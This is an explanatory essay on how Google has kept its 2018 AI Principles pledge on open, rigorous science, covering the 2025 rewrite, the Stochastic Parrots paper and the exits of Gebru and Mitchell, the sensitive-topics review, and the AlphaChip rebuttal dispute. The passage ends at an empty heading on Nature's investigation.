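# Google's 2018 pledge of open, rigorous AI science, and how it has been kept

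## What Google promised in 2018, and how the wording changed in 2025

In June 2018, Google published its AI Principles, a public statement on how it would develop and use artificial intelligence. The statement set out seven objectives, on matters such as bias, safety and privacy, and listed four kinds of application that Google said it would not pursue, including weapons. The sixth objective, headed "Uphold high standards of scientific excellence", was a pledge about how Google would do research and what it would do with the results. Google rewrote the whole statement in February 2025 and no longer listed the sixth objective separately.

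The principles came out of a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). On 1 June, Google told staff that it would let the contract lapse the following March, Fortune reported in *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Pichai and the company's founders had been working on the principles since the backlash began, according to 9to5Google's *Google’s AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability*, and he announced them that month. The dispute was about weapons, which may be why Google worded its ban on weapons much more firmly than its pledge on science.

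### The sixth objective, clause by clause

The pledge has five sentences, and their verbs differ in strength. Google first describes technological innovation as rooted in the scientific method and a commitment to "open inquiry, intellectual rigor ...". This shows what Google considers good science, which is useful for judging the company later, but it is not a promise that Google could break. Google then predicts that AI tools could open up new research in fields such as biology and medicine. In the third sentence, it aspires to "high standards of scientific excellence", which it could fail to meet without breaking the pledge.

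Google says what it "will" do only in the last two sentences. It will work with "a range of stakeholders" on leadership in the field, "drawing on scientifically rigorous and multidisciplinary approaches", and it will "responsibly share AI knowledge by publishing educational materials, best practices, and research". These promises are loose, because Google did not say who counts as a stakeholder or which disciplines it had in mind. It also said the purpose of publishing was to help more people build useful AI applications. A paper on a faster way to train a translation system clearly fits that purpose, but a paper arguing that a popular kind of AI system does harm fits only on the reasonable assumption, which Google did not state, that builders need to know about harms.

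Google did not say how many papers it would publish, what share of its findings it would release, or by when. It gave individual researchers no right to publish, and it named nobody to hear a complaint from an author whose paper the company had stopped. In the fourth objective, Google promised that its AI systems would offer people "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal", but it promised its own scientists nothing similar. The pledge may not even cover research papers, since Google presented all seven objectives as objectives for "AI applications", and a paper is not obviously an application.

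Despite that evidence, the pledge is hard to dismiss as decoration, because Pichai's introduction called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Google continued to treat them that way. In its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), the company said that it assessed each project against the full set of principles, and it counted publishing research among its projects. In its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), it described the principles as a means of holding itself accountable for how it both researches and develops AI. It is therefore fair to treat the pledge as a standard of conduct that Google chose for itself. The pledge is probably too vague to sue over, but it is specific enough to compare with what the company did.

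### What "responsibly" allows

The word "responsibly" in "responsibly share" lets Google hold back work that could hurt people. Read broadly, it also lets the company hold back anything it thinks unwise to release, including a paper that would help a rival or make a Google product look bad.

An early case fits the narrow reading, because the danger was to outsiders and Google explained its decision publicly. Google researchers wrote a paper on a speech synthesiser that, after one large round of training, could learn a new voice from far less data than usual. The method could help people who had lost their voices to illness or surgery, but it could also help a fraudster imitate someone or get past a voice-activated lock. In its 2019 update, Google said its reviewers had judged the paper's risk to be limited, because the method needed better recordings than could be found online and listeners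 could still tell the copy from the real speaker. Google approved the paper but said it did not plan to release the models, or the code for building voices from arbitrary recordings.

The rest of the 2018 text also mostly supports the narrow reading. Its lists of what Google will weigh or refuse concern harm to people, and do not give commercial advantage as a reason to withhold research. But Google did not rule out that reason either, and in the first objective it reserved the decision on when to offer technologies "on a non-commercial basis".

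Worry about rivals goes back years at Google. Before the company published its 2004 paper on MapReduce, a system for spreading a large computation over many machines, staff debated whether to publish it, and some feared it would help competitors, according to a post on ezyang's personal blog (2012).

In practice, under the broad reading, nobody outside a company can check why it withheld a paper. A company that withholds a paper because it is dangerous can usually name the danger, at least in outline, as Google did with the synthesiser. But a company can also call a paper dangerous when it is withholding it for its own benefit, and outsiders cannot tell the difference because they cannot read the paper in either case.

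### Publishing at Google around 2018

Google was open about its research by industry standards when it made the pledge. On *Publications*, an undated web page, Google said that it published hundreds of research papers a year and that this let it share ideas with other scientists and learn from them. The page listed 1,019 publications under machine intelligence, the most in any of its 22 research areas. Google counted 79 papers on AI ethics, fairness, explainability, privacy and security, and 12 new open-source tools, for the first year of the principles. DeepMind, then a separate laboratory under the same parent company, was similarly open. Its operating principles included "Scientific excellence and integrity", and DeepMind (2022) pointed out that it had released AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to the wider scientific community.

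The best-known example is the transformer, a neural network design that eight researchers at Google published in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language systems mostly processed sentences one word at a time, which made them slow to train. A transformer processes a whole passage at once and calculates how relevant each word is to every other. The paper gave enough detail for others to rebuild the design, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model, released in June 2018, the same month as the AI Principles. Nearly all of today's large language models (AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language) are based on versions of this design. Google Research still lists the transformer among the technologies it has released for others to build on, according to *Catalyzing scientific impact through global partnerships and open resources*, thenote.app's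 summary of a Google Research post.

This may be the best example of the sharing that Google promised, and it may also have helped Google's competitors more than any other. Both points are relevant to the limits on publishing that journalists reported from 2023 on.

### Two kinds of review

Before a Google researcher can send a paper to a conference or journal, the company must approve it through internal publication review. Most firms that employ scientists have a similar process, typically to catch trade secrets, personal data and inventions that the firm may want to patent. Once submitted, the paper goes through peer review, in which researchers from other institutions, usually anonymous and unpaid, assess whether the methods are sound, whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the work adds anything to what the field already knows.

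If a peer reviewer turns down a paper, the author can revise it and submit it to another venue, but a company that refuses permission to publish keeps the paper out of every venue. Because the company reviews papers first, outside reviewers never see the ones it stops.

None of this makes internal review improper, but it becomes awkward when the company's reviewers judge scholarship, such as whether a paper cites the right literature. That is the job of peer reviewers, who have no product to protect. A company's reviewers may raise the same objection in good faith, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they have.

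### The February 2025 text

In February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives with three principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and "collaborative progress, together". Press coverage, such as SiliconANGLE's (2025), focused on the removal of the promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Some phrases from the sixth objective appear in different places in the new text, Google's *AI Principles*, and others were removed.

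| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | "open inquiry, intellectual rigor, integrity, and collaboration" | "rigorous application of the scientific method, rapid iteration, and open inquiry" |
| Quality | Aspires to "high standards of scientific excellence" | No counterpart |
| AI as a tool for science | Could open new research in biology, chemistry, medicine and environmental science | Using AI to speed up discovery in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics and mathematics |
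| Outsiders | "scientifically rigorous and multidisciplinary approaches", with a range of stakeholders | Collaborating with researchers in industry and academia; engaging governments and civil society |
| Sharing | Will publish educational materials, best practices and research | "sharing our learnings with the ecosystem", on safety and security; making breakthroughs "broadly available" |

In 2025 Google kept much of the scientific vocabulary. It still refers to the scientific method and open inquiry, but lists "rapid iteration", more a product developer's virtue than a scientist's, between them. It dropped "integrity" and "multidisciplinary". It now describes outsiders as partners in making breakthroughs and meeting challenges, whereas in 2018 it said it would draw on their approaches.

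The biggest loss is the promise to publish research. No form of the word "publish" appears in the 2025 principles. Google does say that it shares its "learnings" on safety and security, but it could do so in a paper, a blog post or a private briefing to other companies. It also says that it makes breakthroughs broadly available, which a company can do by selling access to a product. The grammar is weaker too, since Google replaced the "we will" of 2018 with "This means", followed by a list of things it is doing.

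Google explained the rewrite in *Responsible AI*, a post by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use, and that governments and standards bodies had produced their own frameworks. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. These are reasons to revise an AI policy, but they don't explain why Google should drop a promise to publish research.

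The deletion does not necessarily show intent, because Google shortened the whole text, from seven objectives with several paragraphs of explanation to eleven bullet points. The company had also printed the pledge inconsistently for years. In the 2019 update, Google cut every objective to a line or two, and the sixth still mentioned open inquiry but no longer mentioned publishing. In the 2023 update, Google printed the promise in full again. An undated PDF of the seven objectives, also titled Google's *AI Principles*, includes the other six in full and omits only the sixth objective's paragraph on stakeholders and publishing, without giving a reason. That omission is harder to explain as a way to save space.

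Google continued to talk about openness. In its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published with the new principles, it counted more than 300 papers on AI responsibility and safety and said it remained committed to sharing what it learns, including by publishing such reports.

Little has changed since. In December 2025, Google's *Our AI Principles* page carried the same three principles and a paragraph on governance that does not mention publication. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of company policies, had recorded no change by late October 2026, but it is a weak source and has withdrawn some of the clauses it once listed from the page.

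In the foreword to its *Progress Report* (2026), Google renewed its promise to share research, undertaking to "share research and tools with the broader ecosystem". That is closer to the language of 2018 than anything in the current principles, but a foreword to an annual report is a lesser commitment, and next year's may read differently. In the post introducing the report, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, Google vice presidents Richardson and King (2026) called the principles "north star standards" that "guide" research, whereas Pichai had used the word "govern" in 2018.

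### Four questions for Google's conduct

Google made most of the decisions in dispute under the 2018 wording. They concern a 2020 paper on the risks of large language models, after which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell left the company; an extra round of review for papers on sensitive topics, which began the same year; and the later limits on publishing, which run on past the rewrite. The clauses of the pledge suggest what to ask about each of them:

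- Did Google judge the work on scientific grounds, as "intellectual rigor" and "integrity" require?
- Could findings unfavourable to the company appear? Inquiry is hardly open if they could not.
- Did researchers from disciplines outside computer science get a hearing?
- Did Google share the research, and where it held something back, was the reason a danger to other people or a cost to Google?

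## The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and the exits of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen researchers within Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory. In November 2020 Google ordered Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names from it. She left the company on 2 December, and Google dismissed Mitchell eleven weeks later. The paper was published anyway, so in this case outsiders can read it and judge Google's reasons for wanting to stop it.

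### The paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reviews existing studies and reports no new experiments. Emily Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, where Angelina McMillan-Major was a graduate student. Gebru trained as an electrical engineer and took a doctorate in computer vision, the study of software that interprets images. Mitchell, an expert in software that describes images in words, is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". According to the acknowledgements, the paper had seven authors, but an employer required some of them to remove their names. Bender (2021) named the missing three as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson in slides for a talk, also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*.

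"Stochastic Parrots" sorts the risks into four groups, the first of which comes from the electricity and money needed to train a large model. The expense shuts out poorer researchers, and the people who gain least from the models tend to suffer most from climate change. The paper asks whether it is fair for residents of the Maldives to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody builds similar ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

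"Stochastic Parrots" also argues that training data, which developers mostly scrape from the web, is a skewed sample of humanity even when it is very large. GPT-2, an OpenAI model, learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of American Reddit users in a 2016 survey were men. Filtering can make the skew worse. The makers of one large dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which probably also removed pages that gay and transgender people had written for each other. Models absorb the prejudices in the text, and developers cannot easily look for those prejudices in a dataset too large to document.

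The third risk is wasted research effort. "Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model handles the form of language without access to its meaning, so a high score on a test of understanding proves little, and researchers who chase such scores neglect other approaches. This was probably the paper's most contestable claim, but Google did not address it in its public criticism.

Lastly, "Stochastic Parrots" argues that fluent text misleads people, because readers assume that somebody meant it. The paper describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means random) that strings words together by probability. The resulting harms could include spreading stereotypes, mass-producing extremist propaganda, leaking personal details from the training data and mistranslating. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning"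 as "attack them".

The recommendations in "Stochastic Parrots" are fairly mild. The paper asks researchers to weigh the environmental impact and financial cost before they start, to collect only as much data as they can document, and to consult the people a system might harm. It suggests "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. It calls for more work on methods that need less data, but not for a ban on large models. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that an academic who saw the submitted version found it "middle of the road".

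But Google had a commercial interest in the subject. It already used one of these models, BERT, in its search engine, and "Stochastic Parrots" mentioned BERT more than a dozen times.

### From approval to exit

Gebru and Bender began the paper in September 2020. Gebru told Google's communications department about it, as well as Jeff Dean, the head of the company's research division, who replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". Vice reported that she submitted the draft for internal publication review on 7 October and that Google approved it a day later, although VentureBeat (2020) put the approval in September. The authors then sent it to the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, an academic conference on the social effects of computing.

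Simonite's article and Gebru's own account to MIT Technology Review (2020) give this sequence for what followed:

- 19 November: Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice. She told her to retract the paper, or remove the Google authors' names, by 27 November.
- 26 November: Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, read her a document listing the paper's supposed flaws. Kacholia had told him not to give her a copy.
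- 27 November: Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page response and asked how she might revise the paper.
- 30 November: Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.
- 1 December: Gebru offered Kacholia a deal. She would take her own name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to settle her team. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain and their allies.
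- 2 December: Kacholia rejected the conditions and told Gebru that her employment would end sooner than she had proposed.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces Gebru's email to the mailing list in full. Gebru described the order to retract, accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices", and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference". She suggested they look for ways to pressure Google from outside. Kacholia cited parts of the email as conduct "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

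Google maintains that Gebru resigned. Dean told staff that she had threatened to leave unless the company met her conditions, and that Google accepted her decision. Gebru says that Google fired her. She had wanted to agree a last day after her holiday, but the company cut off her email before she returned. Vice reported that Bengio knew of no resignation, and that California law treats a worker as fired if she gives notice for a certain date and her employer removes her at once. Gebru had not yet named a date, so the rule applies less clearly to her than Vice suggested. Still, Google chose the date and cited her behaviour as a reason, so "fired" is the more accurate word, even though she had said she might leave.

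### Dean's objections and the reply

Dean set out Google's case in an email to staff on 3 December. He wrote that the authors had given the company a day's notice when it required two weeks, and had submitted the paper without waiting for reviewers' comments. A team from several parts of Google then reviewed it and found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it "ignored too much relevant research", in particular newer work on making large models more efficient and reducing their bias.

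Gebru's colleagues answered on 7 December in a letter that Google Walkout for Real Change, a group of employees, published. They said that most internal reviews took place right before the deadline and 41% after it. That figure comes from one side of the dispute, and it does not show that this paper met the two-week rule. If the figure is right, though, Google often let other papers break the rule, so lateness alone cannot explain why it stopped this one. Google had also approved the draft at short notice.

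The letter was harsher about what happened after the approval. Nearly 30 colleagues had commented on the draft, but the leaders who rejected it gave no written feedback and did not let the authors speak to the critics. They also did not allow a revision, although the final version was not due for more than a month. Simonite reported that Google explained the secrecy by saying managers feared Gebru would spread their comments around the company.

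The complaint about missing research was also unusual. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". MIT Technology Review quoted him in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, whose reporter had obtained the draft. The draft had 128 references and did mention work on smaller, cheaper models and on measuring bias, though the authors argued that this work did not go far enough. Bender said she was "very open" to adding more. Dean may have had particular studies on reducing bias in mind, but he named none in his email, so that part of his case is hard to assess.

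According to Gebru's memory and her notes from the time, the document that Bengio read out also complained that the paper was too bleak, and claimed that Google had "engineered to avoid" the pitfalls in all its own uses of language models. That claim defends Google's products but has little to do with whether a survey of the field is accurate. Dean did not repeat it in his email. One employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with other teams working on responsible AI. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper or why, so a commercial motive is plausible but unproven.

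The conference's peer reviewers accepted the paper, and the authors presented it on 10 March 2021, according to UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021). Acceptance is good evidence that the paper was fit to publish, but weaker evidence about the October draft, because the authors kept revising it and were still checking web sources in late January.

### The carbon estimate

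Dean's complaint about energy is the easiest to test, because the paper cites an emissions estimate that later research corrected. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), the source of that figure, estimated that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That equals 57 years of emissions for the average person, at about five tonnes a year.

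The procedure was a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many model designs to find a good one, and it takes far more computing than training a single model. Strubell and colleagues estimated emissions of 1,438 pounds, or about 0.65 tonnes, for one training run of BERT, less than a four-hundredth of the 284 tonnes for the search. Bender and colleagues cited both examples and compared BERT's energy use to that of a flight across America, but the figure for the search is much more striking.

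In April 2021 David Patterson, Dean and others published *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, which revised the estimate for the search far downwards. They wrote that people had misunderstood how developers build models, what hardware and data centres they use, and how much the mix of energy sources varies. A year later Patterson, Gonzalez, Dean and colleagues wrote in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) that estimates for papers that did not report their own emissions had been off by 100 to 100,000 times. If the 284-tonne estimate were 100 times too high, the low end of that range, the correct figure would be just under three tonnes, or about seven months of one person's emissions.

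Dean was therefore right that efficiency matters a great deal and that the paper made one kind of training look much more polluting than it was. But he had said the paper disregarded "subsequent research", and it could not have cited the research that corrected this figure, which appeared four months after his email and a month after the paper.

"Stochastic Parrots" could have warned readers that the 284 tonnes was very uncertain, citing Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019). Their paper, *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, had explained that emissions depend on where the servers are, which grid supplies them, what hardware they use and how long the training lasts. They had also released a calculator for making estimates. Google could probably have given the authors a more accurate figure in November 2020, because its own researchers had run the search in question.

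Dean raised this objection so often inside Google, Simonite reported, that some researchers joked that his tombstone would read "I have an objection to Parrots section three". Correcting a few sentences in that section, one of the paper's eight, would have met the objection, and there was time to do it. The passage on who bears the environmental harm would have been somewhat weaker, but the advice to report energy use would have stood, and Patterson, Dean and their co-authors gave the same advice in 2021. The carbon figure has no bearing on the paper's discussion of training data, stereotypes or misleading text.

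### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell had argued to executives that publishing the paper would help show the company could police itself. After Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a script to search her corporate Gmail account for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory, according to Simonite's sources inside Google. She believed that sexism and racism had played a part in Gebru's exit. On 20 January 2021, Google said that Mitchell had triggered an internal security system and that the company had suspended her.

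Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February. It said she had broken its conduct and security rules several times, including by removing confidential business documents. It did not cite the paper. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity".

These accounts can both be true. Using a script to pull files from a corporate account could well break security rules, whatever the purpose, and a company can enforce such rules more eagerly against a critic. Since the stated grounds had nothing to do with publishing, Mitchell's dismissal is weak evidence about whether Google kept its pledge on research. It mattered more in practice, because Google had now removed both leaders of a team known for studying the harms of its technology. Gebru and Mitchell had also persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists, in line with the multidisciplinary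 approach Google had promised in 2018.

### Protests and Google's response

By 15 December 2020, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition that condemned Gebru's removal as "unprecedented research censorship". The signatories treated the 2018 principles as binding on research, calling on Google Research to support work that honours "the commitments made in Google's AI Principles", according to the text Gizmodo printed.

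The Ethical AI team sent its own letter to Pichai on 16 December. The team wanted Kacholia out of its chain of command, explaining, "We have lost trust in her as a leader" (Fortune, 2020). It also asked Google to offer Gebru her job back at a higher level (WCLK, 2020). Google did not reinstate her. David Baker, a director with 16 years at the company, resigned over her treatment, and Bengio later left for Apple.

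Some computer scientists outside Google refused to review its AI papers until it changed its position on Gebru. By one analysis, Google contributed more to AI research conferences than any other organisation, so a large boycott could have harmed it. VentureBeat, which reported the refusals, did not say how many people had joined. The organisers of the conference that accepted the paper also dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who studies AI's effects on society, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company.

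In February 2021 Dean emailed staff that a review of Gebru's exit had finished. He wrote that he was sorry Google had not "handled this situation with more sensitivity", but he did not withdraw his judgement of the paper. The company would start grading executives on workforce diversity goals and would hire more human resources staff, NDTV reported. These measures answered some of Gebru's complaints about how Google treated its employees. Dean also promised researchers firmer guidance on "Google's research goals and priorities". A Google source later said this meant lawyers and product teams would be more involved in sensitive or commercial projects.

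## Extra review of papers on sensitive topics, 2020 to 2022

Google had brought lawyers into its research process before Gebru left. Three employees said it began its "sensitive topics" review in June 2020. Reuters revealed the review that December, in a report that Insurance Journal ran under the title *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

Google already checked papers for trade secrets. Under the new policy, it also asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they studied certain topics, which could discourage a study before it began.

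An internal web page listed dozens of subjects, including bias in Google's own services, systems that recommend content, the analysis of faces and emotions, and the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. It also listed China, Iran, Israel, Covid-19, religion, the oil industry, insurance, location data, telecoms, home security and self-driving vehicles. Some of these are sensitive for people outside Google, since software that sorts people by race or politics could help a government persecute them. But a study of bias in Google's services is sensitive mainly for Google, and Google or its parent company also had businesses in home security, self-driving vehicles and content recommendation.

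Google declined to comment to Reuters, but it had explained to staff on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". A company with more than 1,000 research projects a year, by Dean's count, could reasonably want early warning of a lawsuit. Reviewing papers for reputational risk is harder to reconcile with the pledge to share research responsibly, because the harm in that case falls on Google.

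### Three altered papers

Reuters found that Google had asked researchers on at least three papers not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was *What are you optimizing for?*, on the systems that services like YouTube use to choose what each person sees. In summer 2020 a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but said they need not hide "the real challenges". The published paper did not credit the Google researchers who had worked on it, and Reuters could not find out why.

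Another paper, from December 2020, was about AI for understanding a foreign language. A source told Reuters that the researchers had softened a passage on Google Translate's errors at the request of company reviewers.

The third, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that a language model can repeat text from its training data, including personal details and a page of a Harry Potter novel. Its authors and Google's reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. In February 2021, co-author Nicholas Carlini described the lawyers' edits in a message to hundreds of colleagues. Reuters obtained the message for *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*, published by BusinessLIVE.

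| Paper | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation systems | "Concerns" that they can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation; a mention of YouTube | They can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content"; no Google products |
| Foreign-language AI | A more direct reference to Google Translate's mistakes | The authors used Google Translate; a separate sentence mentions fixing "inaccurate translations" |
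| Training data | "Concerns" and "dangers"; possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law | "Considerations" and "risks"; no discussion of the legal dangers |

Carlini called edits such as changing "dangers" to "risks" "deeply insidious", though they alter a paper's tone and a reader still learns that the problem exists. Removing a result is more serious, and according to his email, the lawyers also made the authors delete their finding that the model had leaked copyrighted content. That finding matters to any company that trains AI on other people's books. The paper kept its main result, as its title shows.

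Google denied that its lawyers had tried to control the tone. It told Reuters that it had no objection to the topic, and that the lawyers had made a thorough edit after finding some legal terms used inaccurately. That is a good reason to strike out "breach", which has a legal meaning, or to query what computer scientists write about European law, but it does not explain the objection to "concerns".

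The edit to the recommendation paper changed more than its tone. Both versions can be true, because the same kind of system can spread accurate or false information depending on its design, but the second would give a reader much less reason to worry. Reuters quoted only fragments, so some of the criticism may remain elsewhere in the paper.

The three papers Reuters counted are few compared with the 200 or more on responsible AI that Dean said Google had published in the previous year. But Reuters could count only the cases it heard about, and an author who expects a fight over a sentence may leave it out. Mitchell, then still at Google, told Reuters that blocking appropriate research on grounds "not in line with high-quality peer review" would be "a serious problem of censorship".

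### The reform promised in February 2021

Google Research's leaders promised changes at a staff meeting in February 2021, and Reuters heard a recording. Dean conceded that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who had joined Google from Uber in September 2020, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the unit's chief operating officer, said teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and guide researchers through review. She said all teams would have it by the end of June and most papers would need no extra vetting.

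Ghahramani told staff that they needed to be "comfortable with" the discomfort of self-critical research. Dean, more guarded, said he wanted research on responsible AI, including its environmental costs, but objected to papers that cited data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" and ignored better figures. His objection implied that Google's managers would continue to judge a paper's scholarship as well as its legal risks.

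It is unclear how much of the reform Google delivered. Android Police, summarising a 2022 New York Times report, referred to an approval process that Google created after dismissing Gebru and Mitchell. This is weak evidence that Google changed something, and it does not show that the questionnaire arrived on time or that most papers avoided the extra checks.

### Two papers on chip design

Google's next public fight over a paper concerned whether one of its inventions worked as well as it had claimed. Chip designers have to decide where to put a chip's large components, or macros, such as blocks of memory. The macros must not overlap, and they must leave room for a great many smaller parts and the wires between them. Designers often estimate the length of a connection from the smallest rectangle that contains all the points it joins:

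wire length ≈ (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

Google's method, which it later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The software places the macros one by one on a grid, and a simpler program fits the small parts around them. The software then scores the layout on estimated wire length, density and congestion, and adjusts its strategy to score better next time. It can also train on other chips first, a step called pre-training.

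In June 2021, Nature published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, by Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, including Dean. The paper reported that its method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat human designs on power, performance and area.

Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google, had the job of assessing whether the company could sell the method. His team and some outside scientists wrote a rebuttal, *Stronger Baselines*. It compared the method with two older approaches, the academic program RePlAce and simulated annealing, a 1980s technique that repeatedly moves or swaps components and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.

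*Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023) quotes the main results from a leaked draft. RePlAce achieved 26% better wire length with about 100,000 times less computation. Simulated annealing beat Google's method in six hours, even when that method had 48 hours of pre-training on the same designs and six more hours of fine-tuning.

### How Google reviewed them

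Chatterjee alleges that Google submitted the paper to Nature in November 2020 without its usual internal review. Android Police reported that some observers also said the paper had not been properly vetted. It added that the Nature version no longer listed two co-authors who had doubts.

The rebuttal met much more resistance. By Chatterjee's account, his team asked for permission to publish on 1 November 2021, and a vice president, Jay Yagnik, set up a special committee to consider it. Its chairman reported up to Dean, as did Yagnik. Chatterjee complained that the committee was not independent. He also wrote to the committee that blocking the paper while the Nature article stood could breach Google's AI Principles, including "high standards of scientific excellence". He says the committee turned the paper down on 23 March 2022, although the Nature authors say the decision came in February.

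Google said that the rebuttal did not meet its standards. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a later defence of the Nature paper, gives the committee's reasons. The committee found the rebuttal's conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments", and noted that others had independently reproduced AlphaChip's results on the original datasets, which cast doubt on the rebuttal's figures for the method. Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat simulated annealing.

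These are proper scientific grounds, and Google handled this refusal better than its refusal of Gebru's paper. Chatterjee met the committee and argued with it at length. But Dean was an author of the paper Chatterjee criticized, so a committee chaired by someone in Dean's chain of command was a poor choice to judge the criticism. If Chatterjee is right about the Nature paper, Google also scrutinized the criticism for months after letting the original claim skip the usual check.

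Google dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022. The company said he had been "terminated with cause" but would not elaborate, according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row*. Goldie told the New York Times that Chatterjee had harassed her and Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about their work. His lawyer denied this, according to Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022), which also reports Goldie's account.

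Chatterjee says Google fired him for reporting fraud, after he said he would take the matter to Pichai and the board. He feared the company was misleading shareholders and a potential customer for a $120 million cloud computing deal. In April 2021 Google had given him a written warning for "uncredible claims" of fraud and misconduct. Google's investigator recorded him as admitting he had no evidence of fraud, but he denies saying so. One executive, Eli Collins, had written in emails the previous November that he saw no cheating, only excited researchers who "perhaps hype" their early results.

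### Does the method beat older ones?

The two sides disagree even about Google's own tests. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind study from May 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 designs to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. They say that the vendors' licences prevent them from publishing the comparison. Chatterjee says that what seems to be the same study was badly rigged, perhaps by accident. He alleges that a third of one tool's runs failed and that the team counted the failures as losses. He also says that AlphaChip's 13 wins came from eight versions of the method, while the commercial tools ran on default settings.

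Outsiders could not check the Nature paper's results because Google kept almost all the designs in it secret. Patrick Madden, a chip-design researcher at Binghamton University, told Reuters that at least one of Nature's peer reviewers had asked for results on standard public tests. "Somehow, that never happened," he said. Google replied that a comparison with human designers was more relevant.

In early 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego, reported tests of Google's method on public designs, after rebuilding parts that Google had not released. Human experts usually beat Google's system, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). The team included Andrew Kahng, who had reviewed the Nature paper and praised it in an accompanying commentary. He had also helped to create RePlAce, so he had an interest in the outcome.

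Goldie and colleagues objected that the team had skipped pre-training, which they compared to testing a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. In one of their own experiments, the method took 48 hours without pre-training to come close to the results it reached in six hours with pre-training. They also complained that the team had used far less computing power, stopped training too early and chosen chips with outdated technology.

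These were strong objections to the 2023 tests, although the team said it had no way to replicate the pre-training. They don't refute *Stronger Baselines*, which did include pre-training. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues in San Diego later revised their 2023 paper as *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, adding designs with more modern technology and fine-tuning Google's latest release. Simulated annealing needed 14% and 13% less wire than Google's method on two public designs and 3% more on a third. A commercial tool needed less on all three, though it may have improved since 2021. The researchers still list the pre-training method and performance on larger chips as open questions.

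Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the method in its own chips. The Nature authors say AlphaChip produced 10 layouts for one generation of Google's AI chips in 2020 and 25 for another in 2022. Google would be foolish to put inferior layouts into a product worth billions to defend a paper. But production use proves only that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, and older methods might have done as well. On the public evidence, AlphaChip works, but Google has not shown that it is better than the alternatives, and critics have not proved fraud.

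### Nature's investigation and the present position

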